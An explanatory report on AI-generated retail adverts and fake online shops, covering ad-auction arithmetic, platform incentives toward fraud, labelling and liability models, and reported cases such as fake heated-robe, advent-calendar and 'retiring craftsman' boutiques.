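# AI-generated fake retail and advertising content, and the incentives of platforms that sell attention

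## How advertising pays for feeds, and what generated retail content is

"Generated content" means text, images, audio or video that an AI model produced wholly or mostly. Online sellers use it for product photographs, shop pages, presenters and adverts. Some of this is ordinary advertising at a lower cost, but some shows goods that look nothing like what arrives in the post, or goods that do not exist. Shoppers often see it on social networks, search engines and video sites. These are attention-funded platforms, which are usually free to use and earn their money by selling advertisers access to their users' attention.

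A platform that sells attention earns money when someone sees or clicks on an advert, and it earns the same amount whether or not the product pictured exists. How much this matters depends on how the platform orders its posts and sells the advertising space between them.

### Ranking the posts

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a user sees on opening an app. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes descriptions of how it fills Facebook's feed. One of these, *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers posts from the friends, groups and pages a user already follows. The system gathers all the candidate posts, except those flagged for breaking Facebook's rules. A lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Further models predict what the user will do with each one, and the system then ranks the posts by a relevance score.

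A second system picks posts from accounts that the user does not follow. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists some of the predictions used to rank them: how long the user will look at the post, and whether they will like it, share it, send it privately to someone on another platform or take a screenshot. Together, these actions are usually called "engagement". The predictions draw on a long record of the user's past activity. Choosing posts and adverts for each user from data about that user is called personalisation.

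None of the predictions Meta lists concerns how a post was made or whether the thing in it is real. This is limited evidence, since Meta lists only some of its predictions and says that it also filters for rule-breaking and "problematic" content. But it fits Cao's (2026) argument in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that platforms reward posts for watch time, clicks and shares, so two posts that attract the same attention earn the same reward however they were made. By that argument, a generated picture of a cottage does as well as a photograph if each holds a viewer for eight seconds.

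The posts bring in advertising money only indirectly, by keeping the user scrolling past the advert slots that open between them. If a slot opens every five posts, someone who stays for sixty posts sees twelve adverts, four more than someone who leaves after forty. Meta says that a different system from the two above chooses the adverts, and the auction happens at this stage.

### Selling the slots

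An ad auction runs automatically each time a slot opens and decides which advert appears and at what price. Advertisers can pay for impressions (showings of the advert), clicks or various actions, according to Meta's *Bidding* page for developers. The industry quotes a price per thousand impressions (CPM) or a price per click (CPC).

A bid per click is hard to compare with other bids until the platform has a guess at how many clicks will follow. The click-through rate supplies it: clicks on an advert divided by the number of times it appeared. Multiply the bid by the predicted click-through rate and the result is the money at stake in one showing. Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, written by an economist at Google and Berkeley, sets out the rule that the big search engines used. They rank adverts by bid times predicted click-through rate. The winner then pays the smallest price per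 click that would still have kept its place:

winner's price per click = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's click-through rate) ÷ winner's click-through rate

In an invented example, shop A bids $2.00 a click and its advert has a click-through rate of 0.65%, so a thousand showings bring 6.5 clicks and the advert scores $13.00 per thousand. Shop B bids $2.50 with a rate of 0.56%, so its advert gets 5.6 clicks and scores $14.00. Shop B wins and pays $13.00 ÷ 5.6, or about $2.32 a click. The platform earns $13.00 per thousand showings, which equals the runner-up's score.

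Now suppose Shop A replaces its photograph with a cheap generated picture that raises its click-through rate to 0.76%. Its score rises to $15.20, and it takes the slot from Shop B without raising its bid. It pays about $1.84 a click, which is less than it bid. If Shop B then uses a generated picture that raises its own click-through rate by the same proportion, it wins the slot back.

| | Shop A's score | Shop B's score | Winner | Winner's price per click | Platform earns per 1,000 showings |
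|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shop uses a generated picture | $13.00 | $14.00 | B | $2.32 | $13.00 |
| Only Shop A does | $15.20 | $14.00 | A | $1.84 | $14.00 |
| Both shops do | $15.20 | $16.37 | B | $2.32 | $15.20 |

The last column goes up at every step. Once both shops have the tool, neither has gained on the other, and the platform sells more clicks from the same thousand showings. A platform therefore has a reason to give a picture generator away if the pictures draw more clicks, though they may not. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) is the source of Shop A's two click rates, which are raw averages for adverts with human-made and AI-generated images. The difference was no longer significant when adverts were compared within the same campaign.

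A small lift in click-through rate can still matter to a single shop because the auction is winner-takes-all. Suppose the best rival's score varies evenly between $10 and $20 from one slot to the next. Shop A wins 30% of the slots with its old picture and 52% with its new one, which has a 17% higher click-through rate. The shop therefore gets 73% more showings and about twice as many clicks.

The same arithmetic favours some dishonest sellers. Suppose a coat sells for $40 and five clicks in a hundred lead to a sale, so each click brings in $2.00 on average. A seller who spends $30 on the coat and postage makes 50 cents a click before advertising, and cannot sensibly bid more than that. A shop that sends nothing can bid up to $2.00, so if the adverts are equally attractive, its score could be four times the honest seller's. The basic formula does not correct for this advantage, although refunds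 and closed accounts reduce it, and an honest shop may earn repeat custom that justifies a higher bid.

### Adjusting for quality

Platforms modify the basic formula. Varian explains that people who have a bad experience after clicking an advert will click less in future, so a search engine may lose money by selling a slot to the advertiser who scores highest today.

Instagram describes a "total value score" that combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate (the chance that the user does what the advertiser wants, such as visiting a website) and an ad quality score, so the highest bid does not always win. The quality score uses feedback from people who view or hide the advert, and signs of low quality such as sensationalised language or too much text in the image. Google lists six factors for its own auction, including the quality of the advert and of the landing page (the page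 that opens after a click), and says a better advert can win a higher position at a lower price.

Google also sets minimum scores. In Google's example, five advertisers score 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs at least 40 to appear above the search results, so only the first two appear there. The first advertiser pays just enough to beat the second's score of 50. The second has no eligible rival below it, so it pays just enough to meet the minimum of 40.

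These adjustments let a platform change who wins. If it applies quality as a simple multiplier, a 10% markdown on Shop A's generated advert lowers its score from $15.20 to $13.68, and Shop B wins the slot back. A platform can also impose a penalty bid, which makes a suspected fraudster pay more than others to win the same auction.

When people hide an advert, the quality scores register their reaction to the advert, not whether the goods arrive. A buyer whose coat never comes finds out days or weeks after the click, by which time the campaign may have ended. Instagram's models also learn from purchases on advertisers' websites, but people buy before the parcel is due, so purchase data alone doesn't distinguish a fake shop that sells well from a real one. Complaints can reach the platform later, and it may act on them, but they arrive much more slowly than clicks.

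Many advert auctions, but not all, use the runner-up rule for prices. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) reports that Facebook at the time charged each winner the cost that its presence imposed on the other bidders. With a single slot, that charge equals the runner-up's score, as in the example. With several slots, the winner pays for every rival that it pushes down a place. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that Google search and the adverts on ChatGPT still use second pricing, but that the open market for display adverts on other websites had moved by the end of 2019 to first pricing, where the winner pays its own bid. The incentive to raise the click-through rate remains under first pricing, since an advertiser that gets more clicks from a thousand showings can afford to bid more for those showings.

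### Tools that make the adverts

Advertisers used to supply their own pictures and text, but the systems that sell advertising slots can now generate them too. An early example is Taboola, a US company that places adverts on news sites such as MSN and USA Today. In July 2023 it made a free advert generator available to all its English-language advertisers. Exner and colleagues report that an advertiser setting up a campaign types in a description, and the tool returns several adverts to choose from, with images from Stable Diffusion 2 and captions from GPT-3.5, both now far out of date. By mid-August, after about five weeks, 6.25% of advertisers had tried the tool, and it had supplied about 3% of the images since its launch.

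Meta's tools cover much more of the job. Advantage+ is a set of automated campaign types for which the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some pictures or video. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) says the system then decides who sees which version, where it appears and at what price. In June 2026 Meta added a tool for select advertisers that works in a cycle. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, it finds out which adverts perform well, generates new ones from them and tests those. One component, Brand Memory, learns a company's tone from its past advertising, CMOtech UK reports. Another writes text directly onto the picture and, according to PPC Land, chooses its angles partly based on how earlier adverts performed. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) says advertisers provide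 context and guidance, and the platform does the rest.

*Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers Meta's October 2026 announcements. Meta's business assistant, a chatbot for advertisers, can now refer back to what an advertiser tried in the previous quarter, and Meta began testing a way for brands to upload their strategy and style guidelines. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a studio that turns one video into several by changing the length, sound, captions or closing scene. Marketing Dive reported on an earlier Meta feature that makes several versions of one picture for different types of customer.

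Amazon sells goods as well as adverts, so it can base adverts on what a shopper seems to be looking for. In June 2026 Amazon Ads announced Responsive eCommerce Creative, which generates display adverts and adjusts them to the placement, the device and the shopper's intent. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes Performance Max, Google's automated campaign type, in which the advertiser sets goals and a budget and supplies its material, and Google's system handles bidding and delivery. According to the paper, adverts from these campaigns can now appear around the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results.

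Being able to produce many adverts cheaply is of little use to a shop unless testing them is also affordable, and the platform has a large advantage over the shop in testing. To distinguish a click-through rate of 0.76% from one of 0.65% at conventional thresholds (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), a shop would have to show each advert about 90,000 times. At the prices in the example, that costs around $1,200 per advert, too much for a small seller with twenty pictures to compare. An automated system can instead start with predictions learned from other advertisers' campaigns, show each variant relatively few times, and move the budget towards those that draw more response.

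An advertising system that selects for response favours the pictures that draw the most clicks, whether or not they are accurate. If it has twenty generated pictures of one coat, and the one with the thickest wool and the richest colour draws the most clicks, it will show that picture most often. Buyers can be misled even if no one intends it, because an honest seller who approves a batch of pictures without looking closely can end up advertising a coat that the seller does not stock.

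### Four things under one name

People who complain about "AI slop" in their feeds may mean any of four things, which differ in whom they harm and in their legal status.

The first is the honest advert made with AI. A shop photographs its coat and uses AI to put a snowy street behind it, or to add a synthetic performer, a computer-made human figure that does not depict any identifiable person. The buyer gets the coat in the picture. Some viewers still dislike such adverts. Researchers call the degree to which viewers think an advert looks AI-made its "perceived artificiality", and even a photograph made without AI can score high if its colours are garish. Making adverts this way is lawful in most countries, though some now require a disclosure label, a visible notice that the advert was made or altered with AI. The usual limits on using other people's faces, trademarks and copyrighted work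 still apply.

Selling a real product with a generated picture that misrepresents it, such as one showing hand-stitched wool when the buyer will receive thin polyester, is unlawful in most countries under rules much older than generative AI. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics in ways likely to affect what they buy. Neither law requires proof that the seller meant to deceive. Both allow exaggeration that no reasonable buyer would take literally, so a seller can usually show a real coat in flattering light but not in a different fabric. The same rules apply to misleading pictures made without AI, such as a stolen photograph of somebody else's coat.

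A fake shop is an online store that takes payment and sends nothing, or that misrepresents who it is or what it sells. For example, a site that ships from a warehouse on another continent is a fake shop if it shows a generated photograph of an elderly couple closing their family boutique after forty years, and neither the couple nor the boutique exists. A shop counts as fake when its identity or entire stock is invented. A real, traceable shop with one bad picture belongs instead in the overlapping category of misleading pictures. Taking money with no intention of delivering is fraud, which is a crime practically everywhere, and lying about the seller's identity generally breaks consumer law even if the goods arrive.

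Fake shops find many of their customers through scam ads, which are paid adverts, made with or without AI, that are meant to take money or data by deception. Two often-discussed safeguards are advertiser verification and ad libraries. Advertiser verification requires advertisers to pass an identity check before their adverts can run. An ad library is a public, searchable database of the adverts running on a platform, which outsiders can use to look for fraud the platform has missed.

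The last kind of generated content sells nothing. For example, a page posts a generated picture of a boy beside a horse he supposedly carved from driftwood, and a hundred thousand people congratulate him. The page may earn a share of advertising revenue where the platform offers one, or it may build an audience to sell to later. The platform collects nothing from the page but earns money from the ads it shows people while they look at the picture, so the post is valuable to it for the same reason a good photograph would be. In most countries such posts are legal unless they defame or impersonate somebody, copy protected work or omit a legally required label. Consumer law mostly doesn't apply, because the people who were fooled have bought nothing.

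## Economic models of what an attention-funded platform will allow

A platform rarely knows that an advertiser is a fraud. Its software estimates the probability, and the company chooses how high that probability must be before it bans the advertiser. Researchers can use economic theory to predict which costs raise or lower this threshold and compare those predictions with what platforms do, but they can't use it to determine the threshold a particular company chose.

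### When a ban pays

Suppose an advertiser brings in revenue r, and the platform puts the probability that it is a fraud at p. A fraudulent advertiser costs the platform c in fines, refunds and lost users, while an honest one costs it nothing. Keeping the advertiser is then worth r − pc on average, and banning it is worth zero. A platform that cares only about profit bans when

p > r ÷ c

If a fraud costs the platform 5% more than it brings in (c = 1.05r), the threshold is 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 95%, so the platform keeps an advertiser that is 90% likely to be a fraud. If a fraud costs five times what it brings in (c = 5r), the threshold drops to 20%. If a fraud costs less than it brings in, the platform would keep even an advertiser it knew to be a fraud.

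Meta's threshold is 95%, according to its internal documents. This doesn't show that a fraudulent advertiser costs Meta 1.05 times what it pays, because the formula leaves out the future value of honest advertisers banned by mistake. If an honest advertiser is worth a further F in later years, the threshold becomes (r + F) ÷ (c + F). With c = 5r, it is 20% when F is zero, 50% when F = 3r and 95% when F = 75r. A high threshold can mean that fraud costs the platform little or that honest customers are very valuable to it. To tell which, one can look at small, new accounts, whose future spending is probably modest. A platform that is mainly protecting honest customers should ban those accounts on weaker evidence.

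The revenue r should count only what the platform loses from a ban, because another advertiser usually takes the slot. Say a fake shop scores $30 per thousand showings in the ad auction, and two honest shops score $14 and $13. Under the runner-up rule, the fake shop wins and the platform earns $14. Without the fake shop, the platform earns $13, so the ban costs it $1. If the fraud costs the platform $14.70 per thousand showings, the correct threshold is about 7%, although a manager who looked only at the fake shop's payments would calculate 95%. The two thresholds are closer where few honest advertisers compete, so a profit-seeking platform has the most to lose from bans in those parts of the market.

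A platform can also keep a suspected fraudster and charge it more. If c = 3r, the threshold for removal is 33%. A penalty bid that raises the suspect's payments by half lifts the threshold to 50%, so the platform now keeps an advertiser that is 40% likely to be a fraud. That advertiser may win fewer ad slots at the higher price, which protects some users. The number of slots it loses depends on how much fraudsters can afford to pay.

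### Prices, checks and liability

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that users join for free and that charges firms for each interaction with a user, such as showing an advert. Harmful firms earn more per interaction than safe firms and are more likely to hurt the user. The platform can't see which firms are harmful, but the more it spends on checks, the larger the share of harmful firms it blocks. A court can order the firm, the platform or both to compensate a user who is harmed.

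When the platform owes no compensation for harm and harmful firms have no assets for a court to seize, the platform admits them and spends nothing on checks. A harmful firm pays the same price as a safe one and costs the platform nothing, so blocking it would only lose the platform money. The platform starts checking firms once the compensation it expects to pay for a harmful firm exceeds the price that firm pays.

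Raising the price would be cheaper than checking, but a higher price drives out the firms that earn least per click. In the auction example, the honest coat seller makes 50 cents a click before advertising, and the fake shop, which sends nothing, makes $2.00. A price of 60 cents a click removes the honest seller and leaves the fake shop. Hua and Spier show that this reverses once the harmful firm expects to repay, for each harm, more than its extra earnings divided by its extra probability of causing harm. Here that threshold is $1.50 ÷ 0.05, or $30. Unless the fake shop expects to repay at least $30 of every $40 it takes, a general price rise drives out the honest seller first. A penalty bid avoids this only if the platform accurately identifies which sellers to penalize.

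A non-refundable application fee works better, because a fraudster who fails the checks has paid it for nothing. Suppose this fee replaces the price per click. To deter the fake shop without driving away the honest seller, the fee per expected click must be more than $2.00 times the fake shop's chance of passing the checks, but no more than the honest seller's 50 cents. This is possible only if the checks catch more than 75% of fake shops. Fees and advertiser verification are therefore weak deterrents if the checks behind them are poor.

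Hua and Spier find that when harmful firms can pay little, the platform should usually pay for only part of the harm, since full liability would make it check too much. Their calculation includes the harmful firms' earnings as a gain to society. Suppose each victim in the coat example loses $45, including some wasted time, and can recover nothing from the fake shop. Hua and Spier's formula then gives a best payment of $15 from the platform. If the calculation leaves out the fake shop's takings, which few people would count as a benefit, the best payment is the full $45.

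Mistaken bans further weaken the platform's incentive to check, because each one loses the platform an honest customer. When the model includes these mistakes, the best level of liability is at least as high as before. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, conclude that economics does not justify a wide shield against liability, given platforms' financial incentives to allow bad actors and the automated monitoring they could use.

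However, the basic model has a large gap, because it doesn't allow fraud to drive users away. Hua and Spier assume that the service is valuable enough for every user to stay, even if all the harmful firms join.

### Cheated users and wary advertisers

If users leave, a platform has a strong reason to police itself. A fake shop can disappear after cheating people, but the platform keeps losing revenue from those who leave or, as Varian noted, click less.

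This loss depends heavily on how victims behave. Suppose a fake shop pays $1.50 a click and cheats five of every hundred people who click. The platform earns $30 per victim, leaving aside what another advertiser would have paid. If a user is worth $200 in future profit and one victim in ten leaves, the loss averages $20 per victim, so the platform still profits from the fraud. If half of the victims leave, the loss is $100 and the ban threshold falls to 30%. Victims who stay but stop clicking on adverts add to the loss.

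Honest advertisers may matter more than departing users, because they supply most of the revenue. If people become wary of all adverts, honest shops get fewer sales and lower their bids. Suppose frauds supply $5 of every $100 in advertising revenue. A platform that removes them recovers the lost revenue if the remaining advertisers spend 5.3% more. If other advertisers fill the empty slots and replace half of the lost $5, a further rise of 2.6% is enough. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang describe related work by Madio and Quinn in which a platform moderates content solely to attract advertisers who care what appears near their adverts.

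Hua and Spier make this argument most fully in their model of retail platforms, where only people who agree to buy can be harmed. If buyers can see how carefully the platform checks its sellers, and take the full harm into account, they pay less on a badly policed platform. Sellers then earn less and can pay the platform less. The platform therefore polices its sellers even without liability, and may check them more than is ideal.

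A platform has less incentive to check sellers when buyers can't see the checks, because it can then cut them without immediately changing what anyone will pay. Adverts in a feed seem closer to this case, since people can decline to buy a coat but can't tell how the platform vetted the shop. In Hua and Spier's extension with two rival platforms, fierce competition can lead to excessive checking, but only if users would switch to the safer platform.

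Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, calculate how much deception a marketplace can tolerate before trust fails. Their sellers either deliver the goods or keep the money. The platform labels each seller good or bad, makes some mistakes, and takes a commission on every sale. Buyers know how accurate the labels are and buy when the odds favour them, while sellers gradually copy whichever behaviour earns more. If too many bad sellers get the good label, honesty stops paying, buyers give up and the platform's revenue falls to zero. The share of bad sellers that get the good label must stay below

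share of good sellers labelled good × (good seller's profit per sale ÷ bad seller's profit per sale)

with both profits taken after commission. In one of the paper's examples, a good seller makes 0.85 on a sale and a bad one makes 1, and the commission is 0.72. That leaves them 0.13 and 0.28. A platform that labels every good seller correctly can therefore pass off up to 46% of the bad ones as good.

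Below the limit, revenue generally rises as more bad sellers pass, but the gain can be tiny. In the same example, if the platform labels 90% of good sellers correctly, the limit is 42%. Raising the share of bad sellers that pass from 20% to 40% then increases the share of visits that end in a sale from 91.6% to 91.9%. Going that close to the limit risks a collapse, particularly if the platform isn't sure where the limit is.

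When accurate labels cost money, Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find many cases in which a platform profits most by paying to make bad sellers look better than the basic ratings would. A platform that can set its own commission tends to charge a high one and label more accurately, since good sellers with thin margins would otherwise give up.

Some of these assumptions make the limit look firmer than it probably is for adverts. Buyers in the model know the error rates and react to them, but people cheated through a feed find out late and may blame the shop rather than the platform. An advertising platform can also earn from a click that never leads to a sale. Both differences would let fraud continue for longer before revenue falls.

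### Advertising compared with subscriptions

If advertising revenue is the source of the problem, a service that charges its users should behave differently. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, compare platforms funded by advertising with platforms funded by user fees. In their model, users differ in how extreme their posts are, and each user dislikes posts more extreme than their own. The platform removes every post more extreme than a cut-off it chooses. If the platform is funded by advertising, its revenue is proportional to its number of users.

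Moderation can increase the number of users. In one example, where the benefit of reading is 0.3 and the benefit of posting is 0.2 times a user's extremeness, an unmoderated platform attracts 54% of potential users. If it removes the most extreme 23% of posts, it loses the people who write them but attracts everyone else, 77% of the total. A platform can therefore gain from moderating even when no law requires it, as long as some users would otherwise stay away.

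An advertising platform removes content only up to the point where it has the most users. A subscription platform is stricter when both moderate, because people will pay more for a feed with less content they dislike. But if neither removes anything, the advertising platform has the less extreme content.

More accurate moderation technology always benefits the subscription platform, but not necessarily the advertising one. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that weak filters can be partly a business choice, even when executives blame the technology.

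The model assumes that users recognise content they dislike as soon as they see it. It therefore fits crude generated posts better than convincing scam ads, because users have no reason to dislike a convincing fake shop until after they have paid.

Many platforms now both sell subscriptions and show adverts. Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026) find in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* that more profitable advertising can reduce such a platform's investment in quality. When adverts earn more, the platform opens more content to people who would pay little or nothing for it. If that content is very good, some paying customers may switch to the cheaper plan unless the platform lowers its subscription price, which makes good content more expensive to offer. An advert generator that raises click-through rates could have this effect.

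Ichihashi and colleagues note that an earlier model by Choi and Jeon gave the opposite result, with mixed platforms favouring consumers. The earlier model treated all consumers as identical, so platforms had no reason to offer several plans and no risk of customers switching between them. The 2026 model assumes that consumers differ, which looks closer to the market YouTube and Netflix serve. Neither result helps much in understanding fraud, though, because "quality" in the 2026 model means how much users value the content, and users know as much about it as the platform does.

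### Rewards that ignore how content was made

The models described so far don't require AI. Generative AI matters because it makes convincing pictures cheaper to produce, and Cao's market-selection argument is about what happens to people who still make things the expensive way.

Cao starts with the decision to check. An editor, a buyer or a platform inspects an item only if

reliability of the check × difference in value between careful and cheap work ≥ cost of the check

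The reliability of a check runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). If careful work is worth $6 more than low-effort work and the reliability is 0.5, the check is worth up to $3. But to a platform that cares only about attention, careful work may be worth no more than low-effort work, in which case even a perfect check is worth nothing.

Without checks, all producers are paid the average value of the items on offer. Suppose careful work is worth $10 and costs $7 to make, while generated work is worth $4 and costs almost nothing. If 60% of the items are careful work, the average is $7.60 and everyone makes a profit. If the share falls below 50%, careful producers lose money on every item. At 40%, for example, the average is $6.40. As careful producers leave, the average drops towards $4.

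Cao writes about work that takes people years to learn, but the mechanism also applies to product pictures. A seller needs a coat to photograph it, but can generate a picture of a coat without owning one. If shoppers can't tell the pictures apart, a seller who bought stock competes against sellers who didn't.

This problem can be avoided in several ways. Generated work may be as good as the expensive version, so that replacing it simply saves money. Cao accepts this for things that people only consume, which probably include a generated snowy street behind a real coat. Penalties can also make checks worthwhile. Cao argues that lawyers now check AI-written citations because courts punish those who file invented ones, which corresponds to a higher c in the ban threshold.

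The step to a single average reward is the weakest part of the model when applied to advertising. An ad auction scores each advert separately, so an honest shop with better pictures can still earn more clicks. Rewards are pooled only for differences that shoppers can't see before they click, and a shop with regular customers partly avoids even this pooling. Cao's evidence comes mostly from academic publishing, law and software security, and does not include measurements of the model's quantities for online shops.

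### When labels pay the platform

A platform could help viewers recognize generated content by requiring creators to label it. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) work out when a platform would profit from this requirement in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal*.

In their model, human-made content has a quality of 1 and AI content has a quality of v, which can be lower or higher. AI is cheaper to use. The platform's detector classifies content correctly with probability D. Viewers value labelled content at only a fraction f of its quality, and f varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, since some audiences mind AI much more than others. If the platform catches a creator hiding the use of AI, viewers apply a further trust discount k, and the platform adds a penalty. A creator who keeps a share s of the revenue then has three choices under a disclosure rule:

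- Use no AI and earn s − the cost of human work.
- Use AI and say so, and earn s × f × v − the cost of AI work.
- Use AI and hide it, and earn on average s × [(1 − D) × v + D × (f × k × v − penalty)] − the cost of AI work.

With no rule, the detector still labels the AI content it finds, but creators face no penalty or loss of trust for not disclosing it. More creators therefore use AI, including some whose audiences dislike it. They save money, but the platform shares only the loss in attention and none of the saving.

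The paper's illustrations use a detector that is right 60% of the time, a trust factor of 0.8, a 30% commission and a human production cost of 0.5. If AI also halves that cost and matches human quality, a disclosure rule with a high enough penalty cuts the share of creators who use AI from 60% to 36%. The platform's profit rises by about 5%, while the creators' combined profit falls by 11%.

If AI content is twice as good as human work, the disclosure rule lowers the platform's profit by about 7%, because labels deter viewers from content that would otherwise have done very well. Wu and colleagues conclude that the rule raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both intermediate. As AI improves, the most profitable penalty falls from strict to moderate to zero.

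Better detection can also hurt the platform. Improving the detector from 60% to 90% accuracy cuts profit by 11% with the high-quality AI in the second example and no disclosure rule. Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about moderation software from quite different assumptions, which makes it a little more credible that advertising platforms underinvest in detection.

The model's results depend heavily on f, the extent to which labels put people off, which experiments on adverts have tried to measure. The model also has no variable for whether content is true, so it makes no distinction between a labelled picture of a real coat and a labelled picture of an imaginary one. It can therefore help explain labelling rules, but not how platforms treat fraud.

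### Paying for what AI leaves out

Labels help in this model only because some viewers dislike AI. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, offers a reason to limit generated content even if viewers don't care how it was made.

People who want a picture of a dog playing with a tennis ball differ in the breed, setting and style they prefer. A human creator can make a picture that suits a particular taste, at a cost. A creator who uses AI gets a picture for free, but it is a random draw from what the AI tends to produce. Engagement is highest when the mix of pictures matches the mix of tastes. If most creators use AI, the platform ends up with too many of the common pictures and too few of the rarer ones.

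In the paper's simplest example, the audience divides into two equal groups and the AI underserves one of them. If that group gets 15% of the AI's output and every creator uses AI, engagement is about 7% below its maximum, and the platform gains by paying some creators to work without AI. If the group gets 20%, engagement is only 5% below the maximum, and the platform does best by not paying anyone to do so, even though the AI still underserves that group.

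The proposed payment is a fixed bonus for any picture that earns more than a set amount. AI produces so many pictures of the common varieties that each earns little, while a picture that serves a neglected taste has fewer competitors and earns more. The bonus therefore favours human work without requiring AI detection.

In a simulation with a poorly trained AI, the bonus raises the platform's revenue by 10% and its profit, after paying the bonuses, from 0.781 to 0.806. When the platform lowers the qualifying amount so that more creators receive the bonus, revenue rises again but profit falls to 0.789. Chaimanowong also runs ten rounds in which each new AI learns from the previous round's content. Without bonuses, the AI's output moves towards a middle style that few people want. The best bonus scheme tested raises total profit over the ten rounds by 8%.

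These gains may be overestimated. The simulated platform keeps 90% of the revenue, although Chaimanowong puts typical commissions at 30% to 45%. A platform with a smaller share would gain less from each extra bit of engagement. The bonus also goes to anything that earns enough, which may include a video of a boutique that never existed, so it could correct a lack of variety but not dishonesty. The scheme suits ordinary posts better than adverts, because advertisers pay the platform rather than being paid by it.

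### Predictions and what would refute them

The models support predictions that evidence about real platforms could contradict:

1. Platforms ban suspected fraudsters on weaker evidence where fines or refunds are higher. Thresholds that stay the same after a large and credible rise in those costs would refute this.
2. Without liability, platforms check advertisers less than they profitably could if they had to pay for the harm. This is wrong if platforms check just as thoroughly in countries where they owe victims nothing as in those where they must compensate them.
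3. Surcharges leave many fraudsters in place, because fraudsters have wider margins than honest sellers. A penalty bid that removes most scam ads and few honest ones would count against this.
4. Platforms don't demote generated content that holds attention as well as other content. The counter-evidence would be a platform that voluntarily gives such content less reach or less money.
5. Platforms relax voluntary labelling rules as generated content becomes more popular. Stricter enforcement during such a rise, without pressure from regulators, would contradict the disclosure model.
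6. If lost trust is enough to discipline platforms, those with persistent fraud lose users or advertising revenue and clean up without being forced to. Years of widespread fraud alongside growing audiences and rising advert prices would be strong evidence against this.

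## Reported cases of generated adverts for shops and products that are not what they seem

Many of the shops that journalists and regulators have investigated send the buyer something, usually a cheap imitation, and then resist giving refunds. This differs from the earlier examples, in which the fake shop takes a payment and sends nothing.

### Heated robes and advent calendars

In the weeks before Black Friday 2026, AI-made videos for heated robes, themed advent calendars and pet accessories drew millions of views. *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026), an AFP report published by Tuoi Tre News, covers some of the buyers. The robes were heavily decorated, some in the style of Disney characters' gowns, and the adverts suggested that H&M shops stocked them. H&M told AFP that customers had asked for the robes, but that it does not sell them and the adverts used its name falsely.

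Tia Evans told AFP that she took the risk of buying a robe because she kept seeing adverts for it on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The repetition was poor evidence that the shop was real, because a fake shop can win ad auctions as often as a real one. In early October Evans paid more than $200 for four robes. The website soon went offline, the seller stopped answering and she had no reliable tracking information. Her bank asked whether she recognised the purchase, and she left the case open so she could dispute it later.

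Another buyer, the blogger Michelle Richard, got better tracking information only after she reported her order to her credit card company. A third buyer paid $280 for a "smart" Christmas tree and was left with a fake invoice. Others told AFP that someone had used their card details on gambling websites.

Some buyers do get a parcel. Maggie McGaugh, who orders these products and opens them on camera, says they tend to be smaller than advertised, with dimmer lights and fabric like that of a cheap costume. She buys mainly through Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, because it refunds customers when nothing arrives. Scripps News covered her parcels in December 2025, so buyers have been receiving products like these for at least two Christmas seasons.

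In *Before you buy an advent calendar, check these warning signs*, Dasic (2026) examined several calendar and gift shops for the security firm Malwarebytes. Each sold a single product, such as a Legend of Zelda music calendar. The researchers found product images with an AI watermark, and a TikTok account with one shop's branding that linked to its product page. The shops showed thousands of reviews, but someone had typed the ratings and testimonials into the page. Their countdown clocks reset when they ran out.

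The Zelda listing describes a player that needs no app or Wi-Fi because each of the 25 discs stores its own track. The same listing describes the discs as compatible with Spotify and YouTube, which a player with no connection could not stream. One shop's checkout offered optional extras totalling nearly $35, including a fee to skip the queue. Dasic found no licensing information, but also no sign that the pages were built to steal card details. The examination covered only the websites, so it can't establish what buyers received.

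### Shops with invented owners

Denny Svehla, a musician in Illinois, saw an advert from a craftsman who had supposedly made flat caps by hand since 1973 and was about to close his workshop. Svehla, who also runs a small business, bought some caps and added a tip. A delivery update later showed that the caps were coming from mainland China, and their quality disappointed him. In *Visual investigation*, a report for ABC News, Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) found dozens of similar retailers. At least three cap shops, supposedly run by George, Henry and Walter, used much the same retirement story. A representative of George's Caps defended the quality of its goods but did not say whether George was a real person. The reporters also visited the Manhattan address of Aluné, a "beloved lamp boutique" with an AI-generated couple in its advert, and found no trace of the shop.

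The British consumer group Which? identified 20 suspect sites and managed to order clothes from four of them (Walsh, *The bogus boutiques ripping off shoppers*). All the parcels came from China, some after four weeks, and nothing matched its picture or description. One "knitted" cardigan was polyester with a knitting pattern printed on it. The clothes cost £200, but seemingly identical items were on sale at online marketplaces for under £40.

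These shops reach buyers largely through paid adverts. One, Avery & Rose, ran more than 2,500 adverts on Meta's platforms from July 2025, most of them by October, while a genuine boutique ran 170 in the same period. Some of Avery & Rose's adverts said a family business was closing after 26 years. Walsh disproved the shop's claims in less than a minute, partly by checking the UK company register, but its adverts were still appearing in February 2026. Meta did not comment.

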